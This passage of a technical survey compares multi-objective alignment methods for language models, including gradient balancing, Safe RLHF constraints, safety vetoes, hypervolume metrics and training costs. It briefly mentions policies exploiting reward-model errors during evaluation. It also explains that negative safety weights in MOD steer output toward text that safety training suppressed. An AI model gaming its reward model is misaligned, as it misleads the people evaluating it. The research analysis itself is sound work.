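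MGDA, not the developer, chooses the weights α. Here it uses 0.5 and 0.5, although the developer asked for 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted sum used the developer's weights, and for steps of the same length, the weighted total rises almost twice as fast along its direction, (0.84, 0.08), as along MGDA's, (0.2, 0.4). MGDA suits a developer who doesn't want any objective to get worse, but it doesn't let them choose a point on the Pareto front.

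MGDA also gives more weight to objectives with short gradients. If the style gradient in the example were ten times as long, MGDA would give it only 6% of the weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, consider this a flaw, because a short gradient often belongs to an objective that training has already nearly maximized. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest average. Dividing by the length restores the even split in the example, and style then improves ten times as fast as safety.

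A second version, P-GAPO, lets the user choose the balance between objectives. It scales every gradient to length 1 and adds them using the user's weights, so MGDA's guarantee no longer holds. Both gradients in the original example already have length 1, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 again produce a combined gradient of (0.84, 0.08), and safety still falls.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. On the reward models used in training, GAPO scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA. To save memory, they compared gradients only for the network's last layer, so the objectives could still conflict in the other layers. P-GAPO mostly beat the weighted sum at fairly balanced weights, such as 0.4 and 0.6, but the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

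PAMA, a method from He and Maghsudi, avoids separate gradients by working with the advantages for each objective, which take little computation. It sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses the weights that minimize the square of their weighted average. Because none of the resulting values is negative, the minimized average equals the smallest one. Advantages of 2 for harmlessness and 0.5 for length therefore give 0.5, while 2 and −1 give 0. Training reinforces a response only when it does better than expected on every objective. Because negative advantages become zero, training never directly lowers the probability of an unsafe response, which falls only as other responses become more likely.

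In tests on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, PAMA did better than a fixed weighted sum and an approximate version of MGDA. Each test combined a reward for longer replies with one for positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. The results therefore don't show how PAMA would handle a brevity objective, which can favour bare refusals.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the user's weights as the starting point and add a limited correction. Their method, RACO, uses a separate DPO loss for each objective. In the notation above, where *g* points towards improvement, each step works as follows:

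1. Compute the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Find the correction weights *p* that do most to help the objective that would otherwise fare worst. The correction may be at most *c* times as long as $g_0$.
3. Reduce every $p_i$ that exceeds the user's weight $w_i$ to $w_i$.
4. Combine the gradients using the reduced weights, scale the result to *c* times the length of $g_0$ and add it to $g_0$.

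Step 3 keeps the correction from favouring an objective the user considers minor. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the second correction weight drops to 0.2, and the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

RACO can still make an objective worse at some steps. In the example with style and safety, the whole correction goes to safety. With *c* = 0.4, the value Chen and colleagues used for instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the update is about (0.64, 0.35). Safety still falls, but at a rate of 0.10 instead of 0.44. With *c* = 0.8, which they used for base models, the update is about (0.43, 0.62), and both objectives improve.

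One experiment compared RACO with other methods by training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of Reddit summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. When quality had 80% of the weight, every method improved it on Llama, but only RACO also improved conciseness. The scores for both objectives measured how strongly the model favoured the better or shorter of two existing summaries, so the result does not show that the model wrote shorter ones. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. On those pairs the two scores add up to 1, and a gain on one is an equal loss on the other, so any improvement on both must come from the pairs where the objectives agree.

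On safety prompts, a GPT-5.1 judge mostly preferred RACO's answers to those of two other methods. But RACO won less than half the time in several comparisons, all of which gave harmlessness at least half the weight. Chen and colleagues explain that the judge prioritized harmlessness, while RACO gave up a little of it for a larger gain in helpfulness.

### Accepting a temporary loss

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that looking for immediate improvement on all objectives can leave a model stuck. A better compromise may lie beyond a region where one objective temporarily gets worse, and a method that allows no losses will never cross it. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, therefore reduces the penalty for a loss when the other objectives gain enough. Each objective *k* has an advantage $A_k$ for each token, and $S_{-k}$ combines the advantages of the other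 objectives. If $A_k$ is negative and $S_{-k}$ is not, the method multiplies $A_k$ by

$$m_k = 2\,\sigma(-S_{-k}/\tau)$$

In all other cases $m_k$ is 1. Training then uses the sum of $w_k m_k A_k$. The penalty counts in full when the other objectives gain nothing, and it shrinks towards zero as their gains grow. The temperature τ sets how quickly it shrinks.

The rule considers whether the other objectives gain, but not whether they gain more than objective *k* loses. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1, and a token has advantages of −5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness. An ordinary weighted sum gives −4.4 and makes the token less likely. With only two objectives, $S_{-k}$ is the other objective's advantage, here 1. At τ = 0.05, one of the values Tan and colleagues recommend, the safety penalty shrinks almost to zero. The total becomes about 0.1, and training makes the token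 more likely. PAMA would give this token no reinforcement.

Tan and colleagues expect the gains of the other objectives to shrink as training converges, so that the penalties return. They acknowledge that the leniency could last a long time if training is very noisy, and they suggest reducing it on a schedule. Their test counts a model as stuck if the other objectives could improve when one is allowed to get worse. But this is also true at a Pareto optimum where the objectives conflict, so the test can't tell a temporary obstacle from a permanent trade-off.

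Average harmlessness did not suffer in their experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the answers. The lenient method scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 9.3 for harmlessness, compared with 5.2 and 8.9 for GAPO. A version without the leniency, which amounts to a weighted sum, levelled off at lower rewards. Results varied greatly with τ, but not in a regular way. The combined reward for humour and helpfulness was 2.72 at τ = 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1, which suggests that differences between training runs affected the results.

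### How much fixed weights can do

Methods such as MGDA became popular in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, but researchers in that field have reported that carefully tuned fixed weights often do just as well. Some results with language models are similar. In He and Maghsudi's smallest test, the approximate version of MGDA was no better than a fixed weighted sum, and when it was used on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, both rewards fell during training.

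A method by Lu and colleagues gives more weight to objectives whose gradients agree with the overall direction of the update. When He and colleagues combined it with GRPO and compared it with fixed, equal weights, it raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.4% on the smaller model but lowered it from 36.3% to 35.6% on the larger one. Each training step took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long. Tuning the fixed weights might have improved their results.

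Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the weighted loss, which is also the goal of training with the same fixed weights. RACO can therefore improve on fixed-weight training only by converging faster or by reaching a different stationary point.

Li and colleagues defend gradient methods by citing theoretical work on multi-task learning, which holds that weighted sums are inherently poor at reaching balanced trade-offs. Like the earlier objection about dented fronts, this matters most when a network's limited capacity restricts the available policies. A more practical argument is that tuning fixed weights takes several training runs, while MGDA and GAPO need only one if the developer accepts the balance they produce.

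### Limits in place of weights

An objective weight sets the rate at which training exchanges safety for other goals, but not how safe the model has to be. Constrained training lets the developer set a limit on harm and maximizes the other objectives within it. The best-known example is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a reward model *r* for helpfulness and a cost model *C* for harm. With a limit *d* on the average cost, a problem of this kind has the form

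$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

A Lagrange multiplier μ, which acts as an adjustable price on harm, turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big)$$

In its simplest form, training alternates between two steps:

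1. Estimate the average cost of the model's recent responses. Raise μ if the cost is above the limit, and lower μ if the cost is below it, but never below zero.
2. Train the policy on $r - \mu C$ with the usual KL penalty.

The earlier example with three responses shows what the multiplier does. Let the harmful answer, A, have a cost of 1 and the two safe responses a cost of 0, and set the limit at 5%. With weights of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for safety, coherence and brevity, A starts with a probability of 38%. A multiplier of 0.25 lowers this to 18%, one of 0.5 to 8% and one of about 0.61 to 5%. The table gives the multiplier needed for other weights:

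| Objective weights (safety, coherence, brevity) | A without a limit | Multiplier needed | A with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 0.39 | 5% |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 38% | 0.61 | 5% |
| Coherence alone | 58% | 0.82 | 5% |

The more strongly the other objectives favor the harmful answer, the higher the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier settles, the best policy is the same as if it had been used as a fixed weight on harm in a weighted sum. The advantage of a limit is that the developer sets how much harm is allowed and training finds the weight.

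The multiplier also leaves the ratio between the two safe responses unchanged. With (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and the limit, the safe partial answer gets 59%, the curt refusal 36% and the harmful answer about 5%. Training for safety alone also holds the harmful answer to about 5%, but it pushes the model more strongly towards refusals, giving the partial answer 48% and the refusal 47%.

Once a model meets the limit, the constraint no longer pushes it to become safer. When Li and colleagues ran Safe RLHF on Mistral-7B, helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02, while harmlessness rose only from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that the model already nearly met the limit, so the multiplier fell quickly. They also describe the method as less stable than ordinary RLHF because it trains the policy and adjusts the multiplier at the same time.

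### Why an average can hide severe failures

Li and colleagues write Safe RLHF's constraint in a stricter form, which requires the cost to be at most zero for every prompt and every response. A single multiplier for the whole model can't enforce this because it responds only to the average cost. In their results, the average cost was −1.83 (reported as a harmlessness score of 1.83, which is the cost with its sign reversed), yet about 32% of the answers still counted as harmful.

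When a limit applies to the average harm score, very safe answers can offset a very harmful one. If 99 answers score −1 and one scores 90, the average is −0.09, which satisfies a limit of zero. Counting each answer only as harmful or harmless prevents this, but then a mild insult counts as much as instructions for a weapon.

Failures can also be concentrated in one area. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for help with weapons. A model that answers every one of them in full and never does harm elsewhere gives harmful answers 1% of the time, well within a limit of 5%. Separate limits for the most dangerous topics would catch this, as would a limit on the average harmfulness of the worst 1% of answers. Both need many examples of rare events, because a batch with no weapons prompts gives no information about how the model handles them.

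### Vetoes and conditional rewards

A veto responds to each failure individually. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to act as a caregiver in conversations with a simulated dementia patient. Their method, T²-GRPO, combines rewards for the care given with a safety check on each conversation. An AI judge sets *c* to 1 if the caregiver endorsed, permitted or did something unsafe, or coerced a patient who then became more upset. Otherwise *c* is 0. The advantage used in training is

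$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\mathrm{care}} & \text{if } c = 0\\ -\kappa & \text{if } c = 1\end{cases}$$

where κ is a fixed penalty. However well an unsafe conversation went in other respects, it earns no credit for that. The penalty also works when every conversation in a group is unsafe. A normalized safety reward would then be zero for all of them, because none is worse than the others, but the veto still makes each one less likely.

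Song and colleagues state that an unsafe conversation always gets a lower advantage than a safe one, but this is guaranteed only if κ is above 5. The care advantage is the sum of five components, each between −1 and 1, so a safe but very poor conversation can score as low as −5.

Adding the veto alone to GDPO reduced the share of conversations with a violation from 7.6% to 2.8%, while the score for quality of care fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The full method also rewarded the model at each turn for calming the patient and replaced standardized rewards with ranks. It reduced the share with a violation to 2.1% and raised the care score to 0.82. A veto during training makes violations less likely but does not block them when the model is in use.

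A conditional reward can also put safety first. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, and a developer could similarly reward coherence and brevity only in safe answers. In the three-response example with weights of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), this would cut the harmful answer's total reward from 0.65 to 0.02 and its probability from 38% to about 5%. This method needs no multiplier, but the developer no longer directly controls the final rate of harmful answers. Reducing that rate further would take a smaller β or an explicit penalty for harm.

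## Comparing the methods by front and by cost

A developer choosing among these methods needs to know how good a range of models each one produces and how much that range costs to train, run and test. Papers usually summarize the quality of a range with a single number, the hypervolume, and report its cost in GPU hours. Both measures depend on choices that differ from paper to paper.

### Scoring a whole front

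To compute the hypervolume for two objectives, choose a reference point *z* and draw a rectangle from it to each model's pair of scores. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, with overlaps counted once. With more objectives, the rectangles become boxes:

$$\mathrm{HV}(P,z) = \mathrm{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{p\in P}\{q : z \le q \le p\}\Big)$$

Suppose method A produces three models, which score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.9), while method B produces one model, which scores (0.8, 0.6). Measured from (0, 0), A covers an area of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.57 and B covers 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Measured from (0.5, 0.5), A's two outer models add no area, because each scores below 0.5 on one objective. A's middle model covers 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and B covers 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so B now ranks above A.

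The choice of reference point can reverse the order of two fronts only when neither dominates the other. One front dominates another if, for every model in the second, the first has a model at least as good on both objectives. Changing the units of a score doesn't reverse the order, because it multiplies both areas by the same factor.

Some researchers take the reference point from their data. Tan and colleagues use the worst score on each objective across all their experiments. In the example this gives (0.3, 0.3), from which A covers 0.12 and B covers 0.15. If we add a third method whose only model scores (0, 0), the reference point moves to (0, 0) and A overtakes B, although neither has changed.

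Hypervolume also grows with the number of models tested. If the true front were a quarter circle of radius 1, five evenly spaced models would give a hypervolume of 0.67 and eleven would give 0.74, out of a maximum of 0.79. Noise adds to this effect, because a model with a lucky score extends the front while one with an unlucky score drops behind its neighbours.

Rame and colleagues also use a measure that needs no reference point. They imagine users whose objective weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, give each user the model with the highest weighted total, and average these totals. By this measure, MORLHF needed many more than two training runs to match a soup made from two runs. In the example, A averages 0.75 and B averages 0.70. But B is better for every user who puts between 0.375 and 0.75 of the weight on the first objective, so B would have the higher average if most users wanted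 a moderate balance.

Three other measures each look at one aspect of a front:

- *Maximum spread* measures how far apart the results lie. For *K* objectives it is the square root of the average squared range, $\sqrt{\tfrac1K\sum_k(\max y_k-\min y_k)^2}$.
- *Inverted generational distance* takes each point on a reference front, finds the distance to the nearest model and averages these distances. Lower is better.
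- *Preference compliance* is the average cosine of the angle between the requested objective weights and the resulting scores. It is 1 when the scores are always in the same ratio as the weights.

| Measure | A (three models) | B (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Hypervolume from (0.5, 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Average best weighted total | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Maximum spread | 0.60 | 0 |
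| Inverted generational distance (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Spread takes no account of quality. If A added a useless model that scored (0, 0), its spread would rise from 0.60 to 0.90.

Inverted generational distance depends on the choice of reference front. Tan and colleagues build theirs from the best results of all the methods they compare, and the front used in the table likewise combines the best results of A and B. A method that supplies most of the reference points is automatically close to them, which is partly why A scores so well on this measure. Jiang and colleagues omitted the measure from their language-model experiment because they lacked the resources to train enough models for a dense reference front.

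Compliance is a weak test of whether the weights control the model. Tan and colleagues report values above 0.9 for their method on BeaverTails, using six settings with first weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A model that always scored (1, 1), whatever the weights, would get 0.90 on those settings. Adding a constant to a score also changes compliance. The best policy for a weighted sum does not generally have scores in the ratio of the weights, so even an ideal model could have compliance below 1. Karouzos and Aletras use a more direct test, counting how often a score moves the wrong way when its weight rises.

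### Why numbers from different papers do not compare

*Bone Soups* reports a hypervolume of 1.06 for rewarded soups, *Merge and Guide* reports 6.05, and *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.36. All three figures are for a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained as an assistant with two rewards, and the first two come from the same team. Differences this large reflect scales and reference points more than the soups themselves.

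Papers also differ in whether a higher or lower hypervolume is better, and in the reference point they use. In Rame and colleagues' version, lower is better. Ren and colleagues' COS-DPO paper plots losses, for which lower is better, but measures the area between the front and the point (1.1, 1.1), so a larger area is better. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) measures from −0.1 on every objective.

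Each point on the plot is usually an average over all test prompts, but Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, divide 200 prompts into clusters and plot one point for each combination of a policy and a cluster. Suppose a policy scores (0.9, 0.9) on an easy cluster and (0.1, 0.1) on a hard one of the same size. Its average is (0.5, 0.5), but the front drawn from the per-cluster points passes through (0.9, 0.9) and doesn't reflect the low scores on the hard prompts.

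The choice of grader matters as much as the geometry of the front. Many papers score answers with the same reward models they used for training, so a policy that has learned to exploit a reward model's errors is rewarded for it in the evaluation. Tan and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 grade the answers of their 8-billion-parameter models, and it ranked two of them in the opposite order from the reward model. A model trained on a single reward scored 1.12 for harmlessness with the reward model and 8.71 out of 10 with DeepSeek, while a model trained with their own method scored only 0.18 with the reward model but 9.28 with DeepSeek. AI judges are biased too, since they tend to prefer longer answers. Tan and colleagues name the lack of an accepted evaluation method as a main limitation of the field.

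A front also doesn't show how far each model has moved from the reference model, and a method can gain reward just by moving further. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone are not enough to justify a new method. They could not measure MOD's KL divergence directly because its greedy decoding gives no distribution to sample from, so they printed example answers instead.

Gu and colleagues show what average scores can conceal. They compared their method, ParetoHqD, with five others on the assistant task, and counted an answer as degenerate if it repeated a short phrase more than three times or contained fewer than five words:

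| Method | Settings of *w* tested | Hypervolume | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 5 | 0.378 | 35% |
| MODPO | 5 | 0.507 | 14% |
| Rewarded soup | 11 | 0.361 | 31% |
| MOD | 11 | 0.355 | 50% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 0.633 | 42% |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 0.753 | 7% |

Rewards-in-Context has the second-largest hypervolume, but two in five of its answers are degenerate by this definition. MODPO has a smaller hypervolume and a third as many degenerate answers. Part of the 25% gap in hypervolume may come from MODPO having five settings instead of eleven, but in the quarter-circle example that difference accounts for a gap of only about 12%.

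The count of degenerate answers is crude. It would include "No, that is illegal" because the answer has only four words, so the test is unsuitable for models trained to be brief. Gu and colleagues blame weighted sums for the repetition, but in another of their experiments the rule for selecting training responses made little difference. ParetoHqD fine-tunes each model on about 100 carefully selected responses. When they used only its first training stage, 6.7% of answers were degenerate with responses selected by weighted sum, compared with 6.1% under their own selection rule. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset gave 36%, so the small, clean training set explains most of the improvement.

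For these reasons, hypervolumes are useful only within one experiment, where every method uses the same base model, graders, reference point and number of settings. Even then, readers also need to see the plotted fronts and some of the answers.

### Training runs, stored models and work per token

The costs are easier to compare, because most of them follow from the number of objectives, *M*, and the number of settings of the objective weights that a developer wants to offer, *N*. In steps of 0.1 there are 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. The figures in brackets are for three objectives and 66 settings:

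| Method | Training runs | Stored models | Model passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | *N* (66) | *N* (66) | 1 |
| MODPO | *N* (66), plus runs for the margin rewards | *N* (66) | 1 |
| Rewarded soup | *M* (3) | *M* (3) | 1 |
| MOD | *M* (3) | *M* (3) | *M* (3) |
| Weight-conditioned model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With LoRA, a stored model is only a small adapter, so storage seldom affects the choice of method. MOD, however, needs extra passes for every token of every answer. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory MOD needs by attaching several adapters to one shared network or spreading the models over several machines, but neither approach removes the extra passes. Rame and colleagues found that mixing predictions did better than averaging parameters in an image-captioning test, but they did not consider the comparison fair because mixing doubled the computation needed to run the system.

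A soup needs only one pass, but each balance requires a different merged network. If many users choose different balances at the same time, the developer has to keep several merged networks loaded or apply the adapters separately for each user. A model that takes the objective weights in its prompt or prefix can serve all these users in one batch.

Ren and colleagues measured training time on eight A100 GPUs in their experiment with Alpaca-7B and the much smaller GPT-2. Each method produced eleven points. The separate runs used a weighted sum of DPO losses:

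| Method | Training time, 7B model (seconds) | Equivalent single runs | Hypervolume, 7B model | Hypervolume, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate run for each setting | 94,156 | 11 | 0.1687 | 0.1767 |
| Soup of two specialists | 17,139 | 2 | 0.1427 | 0.1840 |
| COS-DPO (weight-conditioned) | 8,520 | 1 | 0.1689 | 0.1942 |

Dividing the first time by 11 gives 8,560 seconds, and dividing the second by 2 gives 8,569. A single run therefore took about two hours and 23 minutes with every method, and COS-DPO saved time only because it took one run. At the same speed, covering three objectives in steps of 0.1 with separate runs would take six and a half days, and covering five would take 99 days. Training five specialists for a soup would take twelve hours.

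The hypervolumes support a more modest conclusion. On the 7-billion-parameter model, COS-DPO and the separate runs differ by 0.0002, which is a tie because the paper reports only one figure for each. COS-DPO matched eleven runs with the compute of one, but neither improved much on the model before fine-tuning, whose hypervolume is estimated at 0.166, and the soup scored below that. On GPT-2, the soup beat the separate runs. Each separate run can concentrate on a single setting, so their lower score suggests overfitting or poor tuning. Ren and colleagues describe their own method as less prone to overfitting.

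Training a conditioned model can take longer than one ordinary run. In Ren and colleagues' web-search experiment with five objectives, eleven separate runs took 14,649 seconds, or about 1,332 each, while COS-DPO took 4,043 seconds, about as long as three of those runs. MODPO took 27,060 seconds because it needed five single-objective models before training the eleven final ones. COS-DPO was the fastest method and had the largest hypervolume. However, the networks had only about 50,000 parameters, and the comparison covered only eleven of the 1,001 settings on the grid.

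Other measurements follow the same pattern. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, MORLHF took 2,273 GPU hours for five settings, or 455 per run. The soup and MOD each took 924 GPU hours to train two specialists, or 462 per run. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO in 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate policy for each setting.

However, the kind of training run can affect compute more than the number of runs. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, MODPO, which needs no new responses during training, took 103 GPU hours per setting, less than a quarter of MORLHF's figure. Rewards-in-Context, which uses supervised fine-tuning, took 132 hours in total. ParetoHqD trains a separate model for every setting but still used the least compute, at 56 hours for eleven models. Generating and scoring extra responses took 84% of that time, and the eleven fine-tuning jobs together took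 about nine hours. Its drawback is storage, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a large collection of fine-tuned models becomes hard to manage.

Mukherjee and colleagues store several policies in little more space than one by having them share a network except for its last layer. They train the policies jointly to maximize a hypervolume. The user then picks one of five finished policies instead of entering weights for the objectives.

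### Costs outside the training run

Every method needs a score or a set of comparisons for each objective. The PKU-SafeRLHF data that Ren and colleagues used contain 83,400 pairs of responses, each judged once per objective. Adding coherence in the same way would take another 83,400 judgments. Some methods can't be used without such comparisons. Gu and colleagues, for example, could not test MODPO on three objectives because nobody had collected comparisons for humour. Reinforcement learning can use a reward model instead, but someone has to train and run it.

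Methods that need few training runs often need a search afterwards. Choosing a soup's mixing coefficients takes little compute only if the developer can set them equal to the objective weights. Rame and colleagues found this close to optimal in one captioning test, but Kong and colleagues found that it lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility on a summarization task. Trying all 66 mixtures of three specialists on 500 validation prompts means generating 33,000 answers and scoring each on three objectives.

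Kong and colleagues also found that the best coefficients depend on the prompt. Safe and risky prompts need different mixtures even when the objective weights are the same. Their method therefore uses a small gating network to set the coefficients in each layer from the model's internal activations. An evolutionary algorithm creates many gating networks, tests them on fresh prompts and keeps those that add most to the hypervolume. The method had the largest hypervolume among the adjustable methods they compared. But the model has to generate new answers for every candidate network in each round of the search, and all the specialists' adapters have to be loaded when the model is in use.

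Developers of weight-conditioned models must also search for how often each setting should appear in training. Lee and colleagues note that MO-ODPO tunes this distribution separately for each task. Trying four distributions takes four training runs instead of one. MAESTRO's adaptive distribution avoids that search.

Safety testing can take more resources than all of this. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one prompt in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 representative prompts without a failure. That means checking 33,000 answers for 11 settings, 198,000 for 66 and about three million for 1,001. Cheaper training does not reduce these numbers, because a conditioned model behaves differently at each setting and needs testing at each one.

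A developer can test each of a finite set of separately trained models. A soup, MOD or a conditioned model accepts any weighting of the objectives, so users can reach settings that nobody has tested. With a gating network, the mixture also changes from prompt to prompt, and Kong and colleagues state that their guarantee does not extend to adversarial prompts. A developer can limit the problem by offering a few tested settings and rounding every request to the nearest one. Users then lose fine control, but the developer still avoids training a separate model for each setting.

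## What happens to safety when the objective weights change

A developer who lets users change the objective weights needs to know how much safety each change costs. That depends partly on how the other objectives relate to safety. Suppose training reaches $\pi_w$, the best policy for the weighted sum, and the developer moves a small amount of weight δ from safety to another objective, *k*. For a single prompt, average safety then changes at the rate

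$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{safety}}]}{d\delta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathrm{Cov}(r_{\mathrm{safety}}, r_k) - \mathrm{Var}(r_{\mathrm{safety}})\Big)$$

The covariance is positive when the policy's safer responses also tend to score well on *k*. In the earlier example with three responses, the refusal is the safest and shortest response. Starting from equal weights, moving 0.1 of the weight from safety to brevity therefore lowers average safety only from 0.80 to 0.79, while moving the same amount to coherence lowers average safety to 0.75. If the covariance were larger than the variance, safety would improve as its weight fell. If the harmful answers were the short ones, the covariance would be negative and moving weight to brevity would lower safety much more.

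Real training falls short of this ideal, and nobody knows the covariances for all the prompts a model will receive. Researchers have tested safety more directly by varying the objective weights, by training a safe model for another goal, and by averaging a safe model with one that had no safety training.

### Lowering the weight on safety

Shi and colleagues varied the weights with MOD, which mixes the predictions of separately trained models. They trained one version of Alpaca-7B on helpfulness comparisons from BeaverTails and another on its safety comparisons. For weights between 0 and 1, MOD's front was generally above that of rewarded soups and slightly below MODPO's. They then lowered the safety weight past zero and raised the helpfulness weight to match, so that the two still summed to 1:

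| Safety weight | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.26 | 7.28 |
| −1 | −11.96 | 7.45 |
| −2 | −13.47 | 8.59 |
| −3 | −13.78 | 8.68 |
| −4 | −14.88 | 7.49 |

Harmlessness fell at every step, and more than half of the total drop came with the first step below zero. Helpfulness rose by at most 1.40 points and lost most of that gain at the last setting. Both scores come from reward models, so they don't translate into a percentage of harmful answers.

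When the safety weight is negative, MOD divides by the safety model's probabilities, so it favours text that safety training made unlikely. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody needs to train a harmful model to get this effect. A company that runs the models on its own servers can reject negative weights, but it loses that control if it publishes the models.

A second experiment was more reassuring. Shi and colleagues also measured toxicity in their mixtures of a coding model with two chat models, one trained for safety and the other for general answer quality. They used ToxiGen, a benchmark based on hateful statements about social groups, where lower scores are better. On its own, the coding model scored 5%, the safety model 0% and the general model 1.1%. The last column below shows the average of these scores, weighted by the objective weights, which is what random routing between the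 models would give.

| Objective weights (coding, safety, quality) | Toxicity with MOD | Toxicity with random routing |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| (0.57, 0.1, 0.33) | 0.63% | 3.2% |
| (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 0.58% | 3.9% |

With a safety weight of only 0.1, toxicity stayed below 1%. This fits how MOD works, because a token needs a reasonable probability from every model to get a high combined score. But every mixture in the experiment included the safety model, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from it. Toxicity was also low to begin with. The coding model was the worst of the three at 5%, whereas a model trained only for helpfulness can comply with most harmful requests.

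### Readability, brevity and safety together

An experiment at Pinterest comes close to combining safety with brevity and coherence. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, trained LLaMA-13B for readable, short and safe answers while also training it on general human preferences. Their method, UPO, learns from answers in existing datasets:

1. Score an answer for each added objective. Readability gets full marks at a fourth-grade reading level or below and none at ninth grade or above. Safety is 1 minus the highest of six probabilities from a classifier, which cover toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit material. Brevity is $1-|y|/T$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length and *T* the maximum length the model can handle.
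2. Add up the scores using the objective weights to get a total reward *R*. Subtract *V*, a small network's estimate of the usual reward for that prompt.
3. Update the model to increase the sum of a preference objective and the term

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\alpha(R(x,y)-V(x))}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The preference objective usually comes from Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that can learn from single answers labelled good or bad. The added term is a supervised fine-tuning loss that gives more weight to answers with higher rewards.

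Badrinath and colleagues tried many weightings of the three added objectives and compared UPO with DRO-V, another method that learns from existing answers. Readability and brevity tended to improve together. UPO's Pareto front had a hypervolume of 0.254, against 0.174 for DRO-V, which means that UPO found better combinations of the objectives. The hypervolume doesn't show what happened to safety as the weight on brevity increased.

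In a simpler test with only readability and safety, the correlation between an objective's weight and its score across the settings was 0.75 for readability and 0.48 for safety. A straight-line relationship with the weight would therefore account for about 56% of the variation in readability, but only 23% of the variation in safety. With DRO-V, neither score had a useful correlation with its weight.

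The weights may have so little effect on safety because they barely change the training. According to the code and settings printed in Badrinath and colleagues' paper, α is 0.5. With all the weight on safety, a perfectly safe answer then counts only 1.65 times as much as a completely unsafe answer to the same prompt, and with a safety weight of 0.1, only 1.05 times as much. Brevity has even less influence. If the maximum length is 2,048 tokens, making an answer 100 tokens shorter raises its brevity score by 0.05, so it counts at most 2.5% more.

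UPO made the model safer than KTO alone. Badrinath and colleagues used the most unsafe tenth of the test prompts and counted a violation whenever the classifier rated an answer worse than the one people preferred in one of the six categories. The violation rate for LLaMA-13B was 44.7% after KTO, 34.9% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 23.8% after UPO. But doubling α from 0.5 to 1, which should make the rewards matter more, left the rate almost unchanged at 23.3%. The extra fine-tuning on existing answers may therefore have improved safety more than the safety reward did. Running UPO with a constant reward would test this.

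By default, Badrinath and colleagues put 0.95 of the weight on safety and 0.05 on readability. When they tried equal weights, the model did worse on the safety tests, but GPT-4 gave it a higher overall rating. That rating combined helpfulness, safety and conciseness, so gains on the other qualities could outweigh the loss of safety.

Their paper also identifies a problem with MODPO, which had a violation rate of 46.8% on the same prompts, close to DPO's 50.2%. Every MODPO update makes the answer that annotators preferred more likely. A safety margin can weaken that update but can't reverse it. In the earlier example, 88% of annotators preferred a harmful answer for its helpfulness. At the start of training, each comparison that favours the harmful answer updates the model at only 1.8% strength, while each one that favours the refusal does so at 98%, so the few that favour the refusal outweigh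 the rest. If all annotators had preferred the harmful answer, no comparison would favour the refusal, and training would slowly make the harmful answer more likely. MODPO's safety therefore depends on disagreement among annotators, or on what the model learns from similar prompts.

### Training a safe model for another goal

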